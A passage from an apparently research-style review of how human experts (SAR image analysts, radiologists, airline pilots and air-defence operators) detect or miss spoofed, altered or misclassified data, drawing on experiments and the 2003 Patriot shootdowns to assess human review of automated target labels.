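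The table also shows that calculating d-prime from pooled rates can give too low a value. In the 80% set, the average rates of 71.0% and 27.3% would give a d-prime of 1.16, but the reported average d-prime was 1.79. The estimates of 1.4 and 1.25 from the 2008 experiment may be too low for the same reason.

These results suggest that a general warning about spoofing could lead analysts to reject real targets along with false ones. When analysts had little trust in the marks, they raised fewer false alarms, but their hit rate fell from 66% to 52%. A warning would be more useful if it identified which images or vehicles to doubt.

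Software could in principle do this by giving a confidence score for each vehicle. In another experiment with 12 expert analysts, *Encoding and Displaying ATR Designations in SAR Images* compared plain marks with marks that showed confidence as a number or a shape. The scores did not improve hit rates, false alarm rates or d-prime. Analysts paid attention to them, though, and accepted more vehicles, both targets and non-targets, when the stated confidence was high.

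Confidence scores would be a poor guide if an attack raised them. In a simulated attack by Peng and colleagues, a classifier confidently labeled a rocket launcher as a tank. An analyst who relied on the classifier's confidence would be more likely to accept the error.

### Searching for a missile launcher

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) tested observers on real radar images of a Soviet-made Scud missile launcher. The images came from an experimental mode of a fighter aircraft's radar, with a resolution of about 1.2 m, much coarser than that of the MSTAR images. Every image also showed a truck of similar shape and a smaller communications van near the launcher. Observers knew that the launcher was present and had to click on it, then rate their confidence from 1 to 6.

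The 12 observers were volunteers at a US Air Force base. None had used radar operationally, although nine had taken part in earlier SAR experiments. Each viewed 180 images twice, once without boxes and once with four boxes marking the possible targets that a detection program had scored highest. In a third of the images, the boxes covered the launcher and the similar truck. In another third they covered all three vehicles, and in the rest all four boxes were on background.

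Overall, the boxes did not help people find the launcher. Accuracy was 79% and correct answers took about 5.5 seconds with or without them. But average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 with the boxes. The table lists accuracy, then average confidence, for each terrain.

| Location of the boxes | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees and bushes | All terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
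| No boxes | 95%, 5.1 | 80%, 4.2 | 63%, 3.1 | 79%, 4.1 |
| All on background | 100%, 5.1 | 61%, 4.0 | 51%, 2.5 | 71%, 3.9 |
| Launcher and similar truck | 95%, 4.9 | 91%, 4.9 | 53%, 4.3 | 80%, 4.7 |
| All three vehicles | 86%, 5.0 | 96%, 4.6 | 82%, 4.6 | 88%, 4.7 |

On open ground, observers ignored four false boxes and found the launcher every time. They did much worse near trees. Among scattered trees, their accuracy with false boxes was 51%, and correct answers took 14.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.6 seconds without boxes. Their confidence was also lowest in these cases, which suggests they realised something was wrong.

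When the boxes marked both the launcher and the similar truck, observers found the launcher among scattered trees in only 53% of images, but their average confidence was 4.3. Without boxes, they were right more often but much less confident. A false mark on a plausible object may therefore be more dangerous than one on a bush, because the reader has less reason to doubt it.

These comparisons are weak because See and colleagues compared each group of images with the average for all 180 images without boxes, when they could have used the same images without boxes. A detection program is more likely to miss vehicles that are faint or partly lost in the background, and people may find those harder to see too. The perfect score on open ground with only false boxes also suggests that the groups differed in difficulty, since false boxes are unlikely to have helped. Averaged over the three groups,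 accuracy was no different with boxes than without them. Some or all of the gap between 71% and 88% could therefore come from differences in how hard the images were.

Other experiments found that good cues help. In a 1986 Air Force simulation described by See and colleagues, operators correctly picked out 67% of targets in SAR images without cues, 93% with cues that had no false alarms, 90% with one false alarm per image, and 67% with three.

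People may like cues whether or not they improve accuracy. Riegler, Stewart and colleagues (1998), in *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration*, surveyed four operators who had used ATR marks on SAR images aboard a US surveillance aircraft. The operators rated the marks' effect on their situational awareness at 4.75 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant no effect. Three of the four also wanted the software to show its confidence. The study did not measure whether the operators identified targets correctly, and See and colleagues found that people's confidence can rise when their accuracy does not.

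### Analysts, engineers and novices

In a 2015 Sandia study, *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues tested eight professional SAR analysts, eight other staff who regularly worked with SAR images (mostly radar engineers), and eight novices. Everyone looked at 20 pairs of images, each with an ordinary SAR image on the left and a coherent change detection image of the same scene on the right. Half the pairs contained a target, which was a change of a kind that analysts look for in their daily work.

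| Group | Correct answers | Average time to answer | Time until first look at the target area | Share of looks within the target area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 74.4% | 9.5 s | 2.1 s | 38.9% |
| Engineers and others | 70.0% | 14.5 s | 3.0 s | 25.3% |
| Novices | 56.9% | 22.4 s | 5.3 s | 17.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the novices did only slightly better than chance despite having seen examples of the targets. This fits Peng and colleagues' remark that non-experts struggle with SAR images. Analysts did clearly better but still got about one pair in four wrong. They answered faster than the engineers, but their accuracy was not significantly higher. With eight people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a real difference in accuracy.

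The analysts' advantage did not come from generally better eyesight or memory. All three groups were right 83% to 85% of the time when looking for a letter T among similar shapes, although the analysts were faster than the novices. The groups also did about equally well on tests of mental rotation and spatial memory.

*Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility* (Matzen, Haass and colleagues, 2016) then examined where the same 24 people had looked. It used a computer model of the early stages of human vision to find the most eye-catching parts of each image. How eye-catching the target area was explained 71% of the variation in how much novices looked at it, but 2% for analysts. Analysts had learned to look for what mattered to the task, even when something else stood out more.

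Matzen and colleagues treated radar shadows as eye-catching areas of little use in this task. When they removed shadows from the model's map of eye-catching areas, the map matched the analysts' gaze 3.3 times as well as before, which suggests that the analysts largely ignored shadows. The match for novices became slightly worse. This part of the analysis used only three analysts and three novices. Ignoring eye-catching areas could keep an analyst from being distracted, but it could also lead one to miss a sign of tampering.

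An analyst who ignores shadows might not notice that a false radar echo lacks one. The Sandia analysts had good reason to ignore shadows because they were looking for changes on the ground, and an analyst identifying vehicles might pay more attention to them. Still, a reviewer trained to search efficiently for targets may need separate training, or a checklist, to look for evidence that a target is false.

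### What makes a target hard to read

Trees and other background clutter also affected experienced analysts. The Australian study *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context* (Ewing, Redding and Kettler, 2007) tested image analysts under conditions close to their normal work. Measures of background clutter and target contrast accounted for most of the variation in how often they detected a target.

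An adversary can change the contrast in an image. In a simulated attack, Cui and colleagues made vehicles fainter against the ground, and the Australian results suggest that trained people would find such vehicles harder to detect.

Adding vehicles may have less effect. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998), ten operators viewed 1,560 simulated images, some containing a missile launcher and up to four cargo trucks. The number of trucks did not affect hits, false alarms, d-prime or confidence, although operators took longer when there were two or three. Performance was worse in heavy clutter and when the launcher pointed directly towards or away from the radar.

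See and colleagues suggest the trucks may have looked too different from the launcher to cause confusion. They also describe a test in which 18 tank gunners identified 15 kinds of military vehicle in heat images. When the gunners named a specific vehicle, they were wrong 45% of the time, and they mostly confused vehicles that shared features such as wheels or a gun. If the same is true of SAR, a reviewer would be more likely to catch a classifier calling a bulldozer a tank than confusing two kinds of tank.

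Finer resolution helps operators detect targets, up to a point. In an earlier experiment that the 1998 study reviews, operators detected a launcher in simulated images better as the resolution improved from 2.6 m to 0.9 m. A further improvement to 0.3 m did not help them detect the launcher, although they dismissed images without one more quickly. The analysts in the Lincoln Laboratory project could request a similar improvement in resolution, but their task was to tell vehicle types apart, which may benefit more from fine detail than finding a large launcher does.

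Processing the image may not help either. In *Subjective Assessment of SAR Imagery Enhancement Algorithms* (1997), Kuperman and Shaya asked ten Israeli image analysts and six aircraft weapon officers to grade 14 SAR images on the Radar-NIIRS scale. They graded each image in its original form and in three versions processed by software to reduce speckle and improve contrast. The processing had no significant effect on the grades. The grades were opinions about how much a person could make out, so the study did not test whether anyone identified more vehicles correctly.

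### Sonar operators

There is much less evidence for sonar. Mine-warfare researchers have measured how well operators read survey images of the seabed as clutter increased and the sonar's height and direction changed. They wanted a baseline for software that detects changes between surveys. Like the Sandia experiment, this work concerns ordinary errors in reading genuine data.

Some of the SAR results probably apply to side-scan sonar, which also produces grainy pictures in which a target can blend into its surroundings. The finding about shadows may not apply, because sonar operators rely on shadows and so may be more likely than the Sandia analysts to notice when one is missing or has the wrong shape.

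The SAR studies offer little guidance on passive sonar, where an operator may listen to a ship as well as look at a plot. To test the claim by Feng and colleagues about human hearing, researchers would have to play altered and unaltered recordings to trained listeners and ask them to identify the ships.

### Staged errors and an adversary's errors

Experience improves people's reading of SAR images, and the analysts in the 2008 experiment rejected most of the wrong marks they saw. But Setter and colleagues, not an adversary, made those marks by drawing ellipses around unaltered pictures of trucks and bulldozers. The false boxes in the launcher experiment came from a detection program's ordinary mistakes.

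A misplaced ellipse most closely resembles an attack that changes the software's label but leaves the picture intact, such as the phase attack described by Eilers and colleagues. A reasonable first guess is that analysts would accept 40% of the wrong labels from such an attack, if the analysts, vehicles and images are similar and the analysts believe the software is right 80% of the time. They might accept more errors from software with a better reputation.

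An attack with reflectors would also change the image. The extra bright spots might make a truck look more like a tank, or they might look odd enough to make the analyst suspicious. The 40% comes from analysts looking at unaltered vehicles, so multiplying it by a reflector attack's success rate against the classifier would not be a sound way to estimate how often the attack would fool both the software and the analyst.

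The analysts also knew that one mark in five was wrong, and they had a reason to look for mistakes because they lost a point for each one. An adversary would not warn them and could choose the vehicle, the terrain and the moment. The launcher experiment suggests that a plausible object among scattered trees would be a good choice.

The participants in all these studies had to find or identify something in a scene, or rate an image or a tool. None had to decide whether the data were genuine. Researchers have tested that ability in clinicians by falsifying medical scans.

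## Experiments with clinicians and pilots given false data

Radiologists and pilots, like radar reviewers, depend on images or displays computed from measurements. A CT scanner measures X-rays passing through a body from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into pictures of cross-sections. A pilot in cloud flies by displays computed from radio signals and other measurements. Researchers have deliberately given radiologists and pilots false data and recorded how they responded, but the radar studies did not include such experiments.

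Tests with false data are easier to run in medicine and aviation. Researchers can alter scans from collections with known diagnoses and keep track of which ones they changed. They can also send a pilot false signals in a flight simulator without endangering an aircraft.

### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues used neural networks to add lung cancers to some CT scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 complete scans, spending about ten minutes per scan. They thought they were making ordinary diagnoses for the first 80, of which 30 had added cancers, 30 had real cancers removed, and 20 were authentic.

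The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. On authentic scans, the same radiologists recognised 29 of 30 cases of cancer and never reported cancer in a healthy patient. None of them suspected tampering, although one noticed some noise at the site of a removed tumour. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that they missed the tampering because of inattentional blindness, in which someone busy with one task overlooks something else in plain view.

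The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the fake, real and removed tumours in 20 more scans, half of them altered. The paper's introduction says the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of patients with added cancers and 87% of those with removed ones, but its results section gives 70% and 90%. The higher figures probably include the errors of a cancer-screening program that the attack fooled every time. The three radiologists made 15 readings of each kind, so 60% and 87% correspond to 9 and 13 errors. Adding the program's five errors of each kind gives 14 and 18 out of 20, or 70% and 90%.

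The warning therefore helped considerably with added tumours but much less with removed ones. One likely reason is that an added tumour gives a suspicious reader something to examine, while a removed one leaves what looks like ordinary lung. The radiologists also called many genuine findings fake and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues think that a radiologist in this position might not report a suspicion.

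Cruder forgeries were easier to spot. In another test, software pasted pictures of real tumours into ten scans without adapting them to the surrounding tissue, which left cut-off airways, visible borders and patches of mismatched noise. One of the radiologists identified all ten as fake but rejected three of the ten authentic scans. Reading the 20 scans took about two hours.

### Altered mammograms and the effect of training

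In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested both software and people on altered mammograms (breast X-rays). They used neural networks to insert or remove signs of cancer in 363 images that a diagnostic program had classified correctly. The program misclassified 69.1% of the altered images, including 95.5% of those with signs of cancer removed and 65.5% of those with signs inserted.

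Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real, without having to make a diagnosis. In an early session, Zhou and colleagues gave them 100 real images without saying whether any were fake. Three of the five called at least 40% of the images fake. Merely asking experts to look for tampering may make them doubt genuine images.

In the main test, half of the 436 images were altered, and the radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. They then trained on 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, with no further explanation. Afterwards they judged 440 new images, half of them altered. The table shows each radiologist's scores before and after training.

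| Experience | Altered images identified | Real images recognised | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience improved overall. The radiologist with 13 years caught more altered images after training but also rejected more real ones. Treating an altered image as the target, d-prime shows whether this was a gain in skill:

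before training: d′ = z(0.51) − z(0.35) ≈ 0.41

after training: d′ = z(0.65) − z(0.51) ≈ 0.36

This radiologist had become more likely to say "fake" but no better at telling altered images from real ones. The least experienced radiologist went from slightly better than guessing to slightly worse. A longer course with an instructor might have worked better than a set of unexplained examples.

Slower readers did not do better either. In the test before training, the most accurate radiologist averaged about 7 seconds per image and the least accurate about 19.

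If the program and the radiologist failed independently, these results imply that roughly 20% (69.1% × 29%) to 49% (69.1% × 71%) of alterations would get past both, depending on the radiologist. The share would be higher if the most convincing forgeries tended to fool both. The estimate also assumes that a radiologist who missed the tampering would accept the program's diagnosis, which the experiment did not test.

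Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to do better against faint noise that changes only the program's answer, because the wrong diagnosis would not match the visible anatomy. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues provide some support for this in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022). They blurred mammograms from 720 examinations to varying degrees, then gave them to ten radiologists and several neural networks. When the cancer was a soft tissue lesion, blurring made the networks less accurate but had no effect on the radiologists. The networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas they found most suspicious. When the sign of cancer was a cluster of tiny calcium deposits, blurring made both less accurate.

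An attack on fine detail can therefore fool software without changing the evidence a human reader uses, as the phase attack on SAR data does. The forged tumours changed that evidence, as a false radar echo or a decoy does, so the medical forgeries are a better guide to those attacks than to small pixel changes.

### X-rays made by image generators

In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) asked 17 radiologists to diagnose 154 X-rays and rate their quality. Half of the X-rays were generated entirely by ChatGPT. Seven radiologists noticed, without prompting, that the set contained AI-generated images.

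Once the radiologists knew that some of the X-rays were synthetic, they told real images from ChatGPT-generated ones with 75% accuracy on average. They scored 70% on a separate set of chest X-rays, half of which came from a specialised generator. Guessing would give about 50%. Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92% and were unrelated to years of experience, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The press release also lists signs of a synthetic image, such as overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very clean fractures.

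JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and synthetic images. A radiologist could correctly identify a fracture without realising that no patient had it. Similarly, a target reviewer who recognises the shape of a tank has not verified that a tank was there.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones. The radiologists correctly identified 45% of the synthetic images and 92.4% of the real ones. They caught 56% of the synthetic images generated from a written description, but only 34% of those made by adding disease to a real X-ray of a healthy person. Altering a real image means inventing less of it, which leaves fewer places for mistakes.

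Wang and colleagues then took the fakes that each radiologist had missed, using only those based on real X-rays, and showed each one beside a genuine X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other. Guessing would have given 50%, because they knew that one image in each pair was fake. If they guessed whenever they could not tell, they recognised about 58% and 69% of the fakes. A genuine image for comparison helps, but radiologists seldom have a suitable one in ordinary work.

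In other studies, radiologists' ability to spot synthetic images varied. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists identified 74% of synthetic X-rays and 86% of real ones, and their accuracy rose to 96.7% when they voted as a group. Voting helps most when readers make different mistakes, so it would help less against a forgery that fooled most of them. The synthetic brain scans in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* were more convincing. Sixteen radiologists rated each scan's realism on a scale from 1 to 5, and genuine scans scored only slightly higher than AI-generated ones. The studies used different generators and types of image, so comparing their scores does not show whether radiologists are getting better or worse at spotting fakes.

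### False signals in the cockpit

Pilots have to act on what their displays show, so experiments with them can also measure what happens after an expert becomes suspicious. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) tested 30 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator and falsified a different safety system's data on each of three flights. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

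One attack set off a false alarm shortly before landing, warning pilots that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. Twenty pilots abandoned the landing, as their training requires in most conditions. The other ten landed, and seven of them had recognised the alarm as false. On the next approach, 11 of the 20 switched the warning system off, and eight landed with the alarm still sounding.

Another attack made nonexistent aircraft appear on the collision-avoidance system, which issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. All but one of the pilots followed these instructions while the system was giving them. On average, they followed between four and five instructions before switching the system to a lower setting. By the end of the flight, 15 had limited it to showing nearby traffic without instructions, and another 11 had switched it off.

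Most of the pilots had realised that the aircraft were not real, because they had received far too many alerts, some of the aircraft moved strangely, and air traffic control could not see them. Recognising the false data did not recover the true data. Turning the system down stopped the false instructions but also reduced the pilots' protection from real collisions.

The remaining attack falsified the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. It led the pilots towards the far end of the runway, about 107 m above the correct path, and triggered no alarm. Four noticed they were too high and corrected their path by eye. The other 26 abandoned the approach, on average about 280 m above the ground and little more than a minute before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed normal until they could see the lights beside the runway, which change colour if an aircraft is too high or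 too low. The attack could not affect these lights because they don't depend on the radio beam.

Smith and colleagues report that all 30 pilots handled the attacks without a major incident. However, each pilot flew without the usual second crew member and used generic controls. The pilots also all faced the attacks in the same order, so an early attack may have made them more suspicious later. Several pilots pointed out that the false beam would be much harder to detect in poor visibility.

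### Noticing, diagnosing and recovering

Dealing with false data involves noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing which data are false and why, and recovering by reaching a safe outcome. *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes* (2023), a report on an experiment by the French and Israeli aviation authorities, makes a similar distinction, assessing airline crews separately on detecting an attack, identifying its nature and consequences, and choosing a response.

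Pilots who notice a problem may still misidentify its cause. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave false navigation data to 30 student pilots in a simulated light aircraft. On one flight, the data led them towards the wrong airport. On another, in poor visibility, it directed them to the wrong runway and overstated their speed. On the last, the displayed speed dropped to zero soon after take-off.

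The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, with beginners averaging 52.3 seconds and the most experienced group 42.0. All of them seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. More experienced students had fewer bad outcomes, such as following the false route or losing control of the aircraft, but students who reacted quickly did not always diagnose the problem correctly. Students at every level tended to look for evidence that supported their first explanation, although Durieux and colleagues caution that they had not validated their measure of this tendency.

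Instrument failure was a reasonable first guess in some of these tests. A real aircraft measures airspeed from air pressure, so false satellite signals alone would not normally make the airspeed indicator drop to zero.

The simulator could not falsify the moving map, so it still showed the aircraft's true position and path. Students who compared the map with the main flight display could see that the aircraft was off course. Durieux and colleagues acknowledge that the map influenced the students' decisions and reduced the number of errors. In a real attack, false satellite signals could shift the map as well.

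In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) use a model of deception on the internet to explain why people can notice a problem but misdiagnose it. According to the model, a person sees something that conflicts with their expectations, thinks of possible explanations, tests each one and combines the results into a judgement. Someone who never considers deception can't identify it, however carefully they test the other explanations. The students who assumed an instrument had failed fit this pattern.

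Gontar and colleagues also tested pilots in a simulator. Pilots under attack reported a heavier workload and less trust in the system, checked their basic flight instruments less often and flew less well. A message from air traffic control that the aircraft might be under attack seemed to reduce several of these effects. Warnings also helped the radiologists in the CT experiment catch added tumours, but led to false alarms.

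Pilots may be able to recover without fully diagnosing the problem. After abandoning the approach along the false beam, eight of the pilots in Smith and colleagues' study concluded that only the vertical guidance was wrong and kept using the same landing system for left-right guidance. Eleven others could not identify the fault, so they switched to satellite navigation or asked air traffic control to guide them by radar. Both groups landed safely. In the French and Israeli experiment, a crew receives a false message that the aircraft is lighter than they thought. If they can't confirm it, they can keep the original weight, which gives a larger safety margin, without deciding whether the message was an attack or a clerical error.

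A target reviewer can likewise refuse to confirm a label without knowing whether the cause was a decoy, a false echo or a fault in the software. This is safe only if waiting is acceptable. An adversary who wants to delay a response to a real target may succeed if the reviewer keeps answering "unknown".

Whether reviewers can recover from an error also depends on whether the false data lead to another look. The radiologists in the CT experiment thought that every added tumour needed follow-up and that a third of them needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, which could have revealed healthy tissue. A removed tumour would not lead to such a test. Similarly, in target review, a reviewer has no reason to request another radar pass for a vehicle that never appeared.

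### How far the comparison with target review holds

The radiologists made almost no mistakes on authentic CT scans, so nearly all of their errors on altered ones were due to the tampering. SAR analysts make many mistakes even on genuine images, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of an attack. Human anatomy is also more predictable than a military scene, because lungs have the same basic layout in almost every patient, while a vehicle may be under a tree, beside a building or partly covered, and its radar image changes with the viewing angle. The radiologists had a better idea than SAR analysts do of what a normal image should look like, and they still missed most of the forgeries.

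The time available ranged from a few seconds for some mammograms to about ten minutes for a CT scan. The SAR analysts who searched for vehicles took roughly four seconds over each one. The mammogram results suggest that extra time on the same picture would not help much if the reader didn't know what to look for. Extra time could still help a reviewer who used it to request other evidence.

False cases were far more common in the medical tests than they are likely to be in ordinary work. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 80% of the X-rays were synthetic, so a radiologist who called an image synthetic was right 96% of the time. If only 1% were synthetic and radiologists made errors at the same rates, about one flag in 18 would be right, and false alarms would far outnumber correct flags, as with the SAR warning software. People usually become less willing to raise an alarm when real cases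 are rare, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more fakes.

Radiologists in these tests also had less information than they would in a hospital. Zhou and colleagues note that a patient's history, earlier diagnoses and older images could quickly expose an X-ray that someone had replaced entirely. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends checking the source of any image from outside the hospital and comparing the image with the patient's history before acting on it. But a small change to a genuine scan would leave most of the anatomy consistent with older images, and a new tumour is plausible. A new vehicle in a radar image would not be surprising either, because vehicles move.

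The pilots had much more to check against than the radiologists did. They could look out of the window, read other instruments, switch to another navigation system or ask air traffic control. Their success shows what trained people can do when they have sources the attack hasn't affected. It is weak evidence of how a reviewer with only one radar image would perform, because that reviewer's position is closer to the radiologists'.

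The medical forgers also had more control over the image than many radar adversaries would. They changed stored files directly, as an intruder in a radar system's computers could. Someone who places reflectors on a vehicle or transmits false echoes can't adjust each pixel and may leave cruder traces, like those of the pasted tumours that one radiologist caught every time. Such attacks may therefore look less convincing than the medical results suggest.

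Mirsky and colleagues think the best defence against altered scans is for the scanner to sign each file digitally, so that any later change is detectable. The standard format for medical images already allows this, although they had not seen a hospital system use it. A signature on a radar file would not expose a false echo or a decoy.

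## False tracks on operators' displays

Unlike the radiologists, who could examine a picture of the patient even if someone had altered it, an operator in an air defence centre may see only a track symbol, such as a small shape representing a missile moving across a map. Before the symbol appears, software groups the sensor reports that seem to belong together, estimates where the object is heading and classifies it. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a convincing false track, even without an adversary.

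### From detections to a symbol

A radar's software first looks for echoes that stand out from the background noise. It records each echo as a detection, which may be little more than a position and a time. The software must then work out which object produced the detection, a step called association.

Suppose a radar sweeps the sky every four seconds and has been tracking an aircraft flying north at about 250 m/s. The software predicts that the next sweep will find the aircraft 1,000 m further north. It sets a boundary, called a gate, around that point, with a radius of, say, 500 m. A detection 1,120 m north of the last position falls inside the gate, so the software adds it to the track. A detection 2 km away falls outside the gate and might start a new track, but usually only if later sweeps produce more detections along a plausible path.

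Every measurement contains some error, so the software does not move the track all the way to the new detection. It uses a filter to strike a balance between the prediction and the measurement:

new position = predicted position + α × (measured position − predicted position)

The weight α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the new position is 1,000 + 0.5 × 120 = 1,060 m north of the old one. The filter corrects the speed in a similar way. Many systems use a Kalman filter, which recalculates the weights at each update from the expected errors in the prediction and the measurement.

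Filtering gives a steadier track but hides how well each detection fitted it. A false echo inside the gate can pull the track off course while the symbol keeps moving smoothly. The symbol may also keep moving when there are no detections. In this example, it would travel 3 km over three missed sweeps.

The software also classifies the object, often by comparing its speed, height and direction with those of known types. Military systems add identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station or aircraft sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is harder to interpret, because a missile, an enemy aircraft and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would all fail to answer.

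Fusion also requires the software to associate tracks from different sensors. If it wrongly treats two radars' tracks of one aircraft as separate objects, the aircraft can appear twice. If it wrongly merges two tracks, it may give a friendly aircraft the identity of something else nearby.

### What the symbol leaves out

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen at its control station. The icons show little about how the software reached those conclusions.

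The operator may not be able to tell which sensors contributed to the track, or whether the latest position is a measurement or a prediction. The icon also omits the alternatives that the software rejected, so an object given a 55% chance of being a missile and a 45% chance of being an aircraft could look the same as one given a 99% chance of being a missile. The system may store all of this information, but the operator has to know that it matters and have time to look for it.

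### From radar echoes to processed displays

Early radar operators watched raw echoes appear as glowing spots on a screen and fade between sweeps. They judged from a spot's size, brightness and persistence whether it was an aircraft, rain or interference, then plotted its path by hand. One person could follow only a few objects this way. Software can follow far more, remove most of the clutter and add reports from distant sensors, but it also removes the flicker and gaps that might have made an operator doubt a track.

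Most of the evidence on what operators have lost concerns their role. Bode and Watts (*Meaning-less Human Control*, 2021) examined 28 air defence systems and several accidents, including one in 1988 in which the crew of the USS Vincennes misread track data and shot down an Iranian airliner. They conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision as software has taken over more of the work.

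Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes the same change in Patriot crews, who went from operating the equipment to supervising its automatic functions over about 25 years. The crews were left with the tasks the software could not handle, but designers paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them.

These histories can't show how many more false tracks operators would have caught by looking at the echoes. The missile launcher experiment by See and colleagues provides closer evidence, since the software's marks raised observers' confidence but not their accuracy. But those observers could see the radar image under the marks, whereas a track symbol replaces the image.

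### When two reports are really one

Operators become more confident when a second sensor agrees with the first. How much more confident they should be depends on whether both sensors could have produced the same error.

Suppose an operator starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a track is a missile and not a friendly aircraft, which is a probability of about 9%. Each sensor is 10 times as likely to report "missile" for a real missile as for an aircraft, so one report multiplies the odds by 10. After two independent reports, the odds are

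1/10 × 10 × 10 = 10

or 10 to 1 in favour of a missile, a probability of about 91%. If the second report only repeats the false signal behind the first, it adds nothing. The odds are then

1/10 × 10 = 1

and the probability is 50%. An operator who treats the two reports as independent will be nearly certain when the evidence supports no more than an even chance.

Many real cases fall between these two. For example, two radars might make their own measurements but use the same rules to classify what they find, so that each labels 80% of missiles and 8% of aircraft as missiles. If the first radar mislabels an aircraft, the second is more likely than usual to mislabel it too, perhaps 40% of the time. The second report then multiplies the odds of a missile by 80/40 = 2, and the final probability is about 67%. In all three situations, the operator's screen could show two sensors that agree.

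These figures cover ordinary errors. If an adversary's signal produces the "missile" report as reliably as a real missile would, reviewers can't use the report to tell the deception from a real missile, however many radars repeat it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The radars had detected real aircraft, with no enemy spoofing, but the software and crews mistook them for missiles. The accidents still show what can happen when a reviewer must quickly judge a plausible but false label.

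The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight towards them. The aircraft did not reply to an IFF query. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

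The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The Patriot software used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying missiles, so the Patriot crew would have counted the same evidence twice if they took the missing reply as confirmation of the missile symbol. The software's flight-profile criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat known to exist in Iraq, and the Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

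A missing transponder reply is weaker evidence of a missile when friendly transponders fail often. Because missiles never reply, a missing reply multiplies the odds that a track is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by 20 if 5% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, but by only 4 if 25% fail. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

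The crew had few other ways to check the track. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had seen that picture.

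Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed. But it would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

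A Patriot missile hit the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, near Karbala on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery detected the jet and made the same mistake. According to the official summary, the matching reports made operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

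The operators were right that they were all detecting the same object. If two radars show an object in the same position, that is good evidence that something is there, but much weaker evidence of what it is if both use the same kind of equipment and software. The summary did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. A shared classification error is a plausible explanation, and the first report may also have made other operators more likely to see a missile.

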